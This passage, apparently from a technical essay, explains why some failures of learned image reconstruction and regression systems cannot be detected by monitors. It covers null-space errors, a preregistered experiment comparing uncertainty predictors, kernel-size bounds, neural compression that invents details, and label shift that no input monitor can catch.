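Gianni's Proposition 1 gives an exact formula for a simplified case. It assumes that the object and the noise are independent Gaussian vectors and that the system knows their true distributions. The system reports the mean of $q$ given the measurements, with the corresponding standard deviation $s$. Averaged over objects and noise, the probability that an error $\delta$ is blind is then

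$$P(\text{blind}) = P(\text{no alarm}) \times (1 - C), \qquad C = \Phi(1.96-r) - \Phi(-1.96-r).$$

Here $C$ is the probability that the interval contains the true value, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The ratio $r = e/s$ measures the error in standard deviations, where $e$ is the change in the true $q$ minus the change in its estimate.

Multiplying these two probabilities is exact only if the events are independent. They are independent here because, in a Gaussian model, the error of the estimate is independent of the measurements, and the alarm depends only on the measurements.

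An error in the null space that moves $q$ by three standard deviations leaves the estimate unchanged, so $r = 3$, and the alarm still sounds only 5% of the time. The interval contains the truth with probability $C = \Phi(-1.04) - \Phi(-4.96) \approx 0.15$, and the blind risk is $0.95 \times 0.85 \approx 0.81$. If an error with the same $r$ disturbed the measurements enough to trigger the alarm 99% of the time, the risk would be below 1%.

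Wider intervals reduce the risk even when detection is impossible. Doubling the interval's width in this example would lower the risk from 0.81 to about 0.17, but every ordinary object would also get the wider interval.

The formula isn't exact for neural networks or for any single object. For example, if a system already overestimates the absorption in the disc, a piece of metal could bring the true value back inside the interval. The null-space argument holds without the Gaussian assumptions, but it doesn't give the size of the risk.

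### A test with predictions fixed in advance

Gianni tested two systems built on the same network, which was trained on ordinary slices and turns 32 numbers into an image of a slice. Both systems search for numbers whose image fits the measurements. The Laplace system describes its uncertainty with a Gaussian around the best fit. The ensemble system adjusts 200 candidate solutions to better fit the measurements and uses their spread as its uncertainty.

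To predict blind errors, Gianni approximated the network with a linear model at each of 100 random points, applied a version of the formula at each, and averaged the results into a score. The score uses the network, the ray layout, the diagnostics and the noise level, but no test measurements.

The test used 240 artificial errors, a quarter of them in the hidden disc. Most were bright spots or voids, and 48 were pieces copied from scans of other objects, such as nuts and screws. Gianni added each error to five test slices with two draws of noise, for ten trials per error. Before any trial, Gianni fixed the predictions and set the pass mark at a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between each error's score and the share of its trials that were blind. The correlation was 0.79 for the Laplace system and 0.84 for the ensemble system.

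The table shows the Laplace system's results for spots and voids in the hidden disc. None of them triggered an alarm.

| Change in the hidden disc | Median shift in $q$, in standard deviations of its usual variation | Average score | Blind trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 0.5 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Faint spot | 1.0 | 0.22 | 35% |
| Medium spot | 2.8 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Bright spot | 5.2 | 0.95 | 87% |

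These failures occurred even though Gianni had calibrated the intervals for this disc. The Laplace system's original intervals covered only 69% of the true values on ordinary calibration slices, so Gianni roughly doubled their width. The widened intervals covered 93% on ordinary test slices. Calibration on ordinary objects therefore doesn't protect against unusual contents in a region the measurements don't reach.

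### Was the learned score necessary?

Much simpler predictors would also have passed the test, as Gianni found in later analyses.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, Laplace system | Rank correlation, ensemble system |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Physics-based baseline | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Size of the change in $q$ | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Whether the error is in the hidden disc | 0.63 | 0.66 |

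The physics-based baseline uses the ray layout, the noise and the definition of $q$, with one fixed value for the uncertainty. It depends partly on the network, because it takes that value from the network and uses an estimate of the network's reconstruction errors. A version without those two inputs had correlations of 0.66 and 0.69.

Gianni repeated the experiment with 20 test slices and with the disc in another place. In all three versions, the learned score did not detectably improve on the physics-based baseline. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, since Gianni hadn't decided beforehand how small a difference would count as equal.

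The choice of errors also made the ranking easier. Nearly all of the errors outside the disc left $q$ unchanged, so they had little chance of causing a new miss. A predictor could get much of the way to a high correlation just by separating the hidden errors from the rest. The result supports a modest use. Before a system goes into service, its developer can work largely from the sensor layout to list the errors the system won't be able to detect.

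Prior knowledge of typical objects may matter more when measurements are weak than when they are missing. In another experiment, Gianni kept all the rays but added more noise to those with longer paths through the object. At the mildest setting, the learned score had a correlation of 0.69 for the ensemble system, compared with 0.39 for the physics-based baseline. But a simple Gaussian model of typical slices reached 0.73, so the improvement didn't require a neural network.

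Rays through the disc improved interval coverage even when they were very noisy. The noise variance on the longest path was 32,000 to 512,000 times its normal level, but the uncalibrated intervals still covered 92% to 98% of the true values on ordinary slices, compared with about 70% when the rays were missing.

These results all come from simulated measurements of small images, with one network and one kind of quantity. The training and test slices also came from the same sample tubes. The score can rank errors, but it isn't a calibrated probability.

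### Calculating how wrong any method could be

Besides predicting individual failures, a developer can calculate how much uncertainty the measurements leave about the true value. If two objects give identical measurements but their true values differ by $D$, any single estimate is wrong by at least $D/2$ for one of them.

*Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) extends this idea to whole collections of objects. The average kernel size measures how far apart objects with the same measurements can be, and half of it is a lower bound on any method's reconstruction error. A developer can compute the kernel size from a model of the sensor and example objects before choosing a network.

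*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) adds an upper limit. If a method's reconstructions are realistic and agree with the measurements to within the noise, it can't insert a false detail larger than the worst-case kernel size, the greatest distance between two realistic objects that the measurements can't distinguish. However, both limits depend on which objects count as realistic, so a limit calculated from ordinary slices wouldn't cover an unexpected metal screw.

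### Undetected and undetectable failures

Impulse noise changes the input without changing the correct answer, which is the opposite of what the metal does in Gianni's hidden-disc example.

For any monitor that checks one input at a time,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of normal and affected inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For an error in the null space it is 0, so the alarm is no better than chance. For pages with heavy salt-and-pepper noise it is close to 1, so even a simple pixel count should work. The manuscript failure was undetected because the model had no such check. Chodavarapu's advice to filter out impulse noise is possible to follow only because the noise leaves visible traces.

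Whether a monitor can detect a failure also depends on the data it receives. Under feature collapse, a monitor that receives only the network's features will miss a noisy page, but one that receives the pixels can still detect it.

### Damage that leaves a plausible input

A corruption is harder for any monitor to detect if it erases information but leaves the input looking normal. Suppose that damage turns a page from 900 and a page from 1300 into the same clean-looking image. Any single date predicted from that image is wrong by at least 200 years for one of the pages, and no test of the image can determine which. A regressor could still report an interval wide enough to cover both dates, but only if it had learned that such images are ambiguous.

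Neural image compression can cause this kind of damage. It uses a trained network to rebuild an image from a small file, and the network may invent plausible details to replace the lost ones. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) shows a photograph in which compression changed the number 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits remained sharp, and Google's text-recognition software read the false number. A JPEG file of almost the same size was visibly damaged and hard to read, so a viewer could at least see a reason not to trust it.

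Hofer and Böhme inspected 552 images and found changes in meaning with all five neural compression methods they tried. An 8 became a 6, and green arrows on a traffic light became round lights. Not every image was affected, and the study didn't measure how often this happens. Neural compression leaves statistical traces that forensic software can look for, so a monitor could detect that an image had been compressed this way without being able to tell which details were false.

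Learned reconstruction of brain scans carries a similar risk, because it fills in measurements that the scanner skipped to save time. If it erases a lesion, a regressor that estimates lesion volume receives a clean-looking scan with no lesion to measure. Ordinary quality tests may miss the erasure even when the true image is available. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calculates that erasing a small stroke lesion of 100 mm³ changes a standard image-quality score by only about 0.03 decibels. Only 18 of the 263 studies it reviewed recorded both such a score and human readers' assessments of the same data. The review doesn't estimate how often lesions disappear in practice.

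Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues explain in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* that people can also deliberately alter inputs to make a model report misleadingly low uncertainty.

### When the same inputs have new answers

A regressor can also fail when its inputs are undamaged. Suppose a factory switches to a cheaper steel, and its bearings now fail twice as quickly with the same vibrations. The regressor's predicted lifetimes are then twice as long as they should be. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that no monitor of the inputs can detect such a change, because any statistic calculated from the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do.

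More sophisticated monitors have the same limit. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for classifiers of tabular data. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch of inputs while staying accurate on a set of labelled examples. The model can do both more easily when the new inputs are unlike the familiar ones, so the monitor raises an alarm when the error on the labelled examples is unusually low.

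Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the new inputs have the usual distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate and $K$ is the number of calibration rounds. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 99 rounds, the limit is 6%. The proof doesn't use the new batch's correct labels, so the chance of an alarm is still at most 6% even if every prediction in the batch has become wrong. In the factory, engineers would discover the change only by comparing the predictions with how long the bearings actually lasted.
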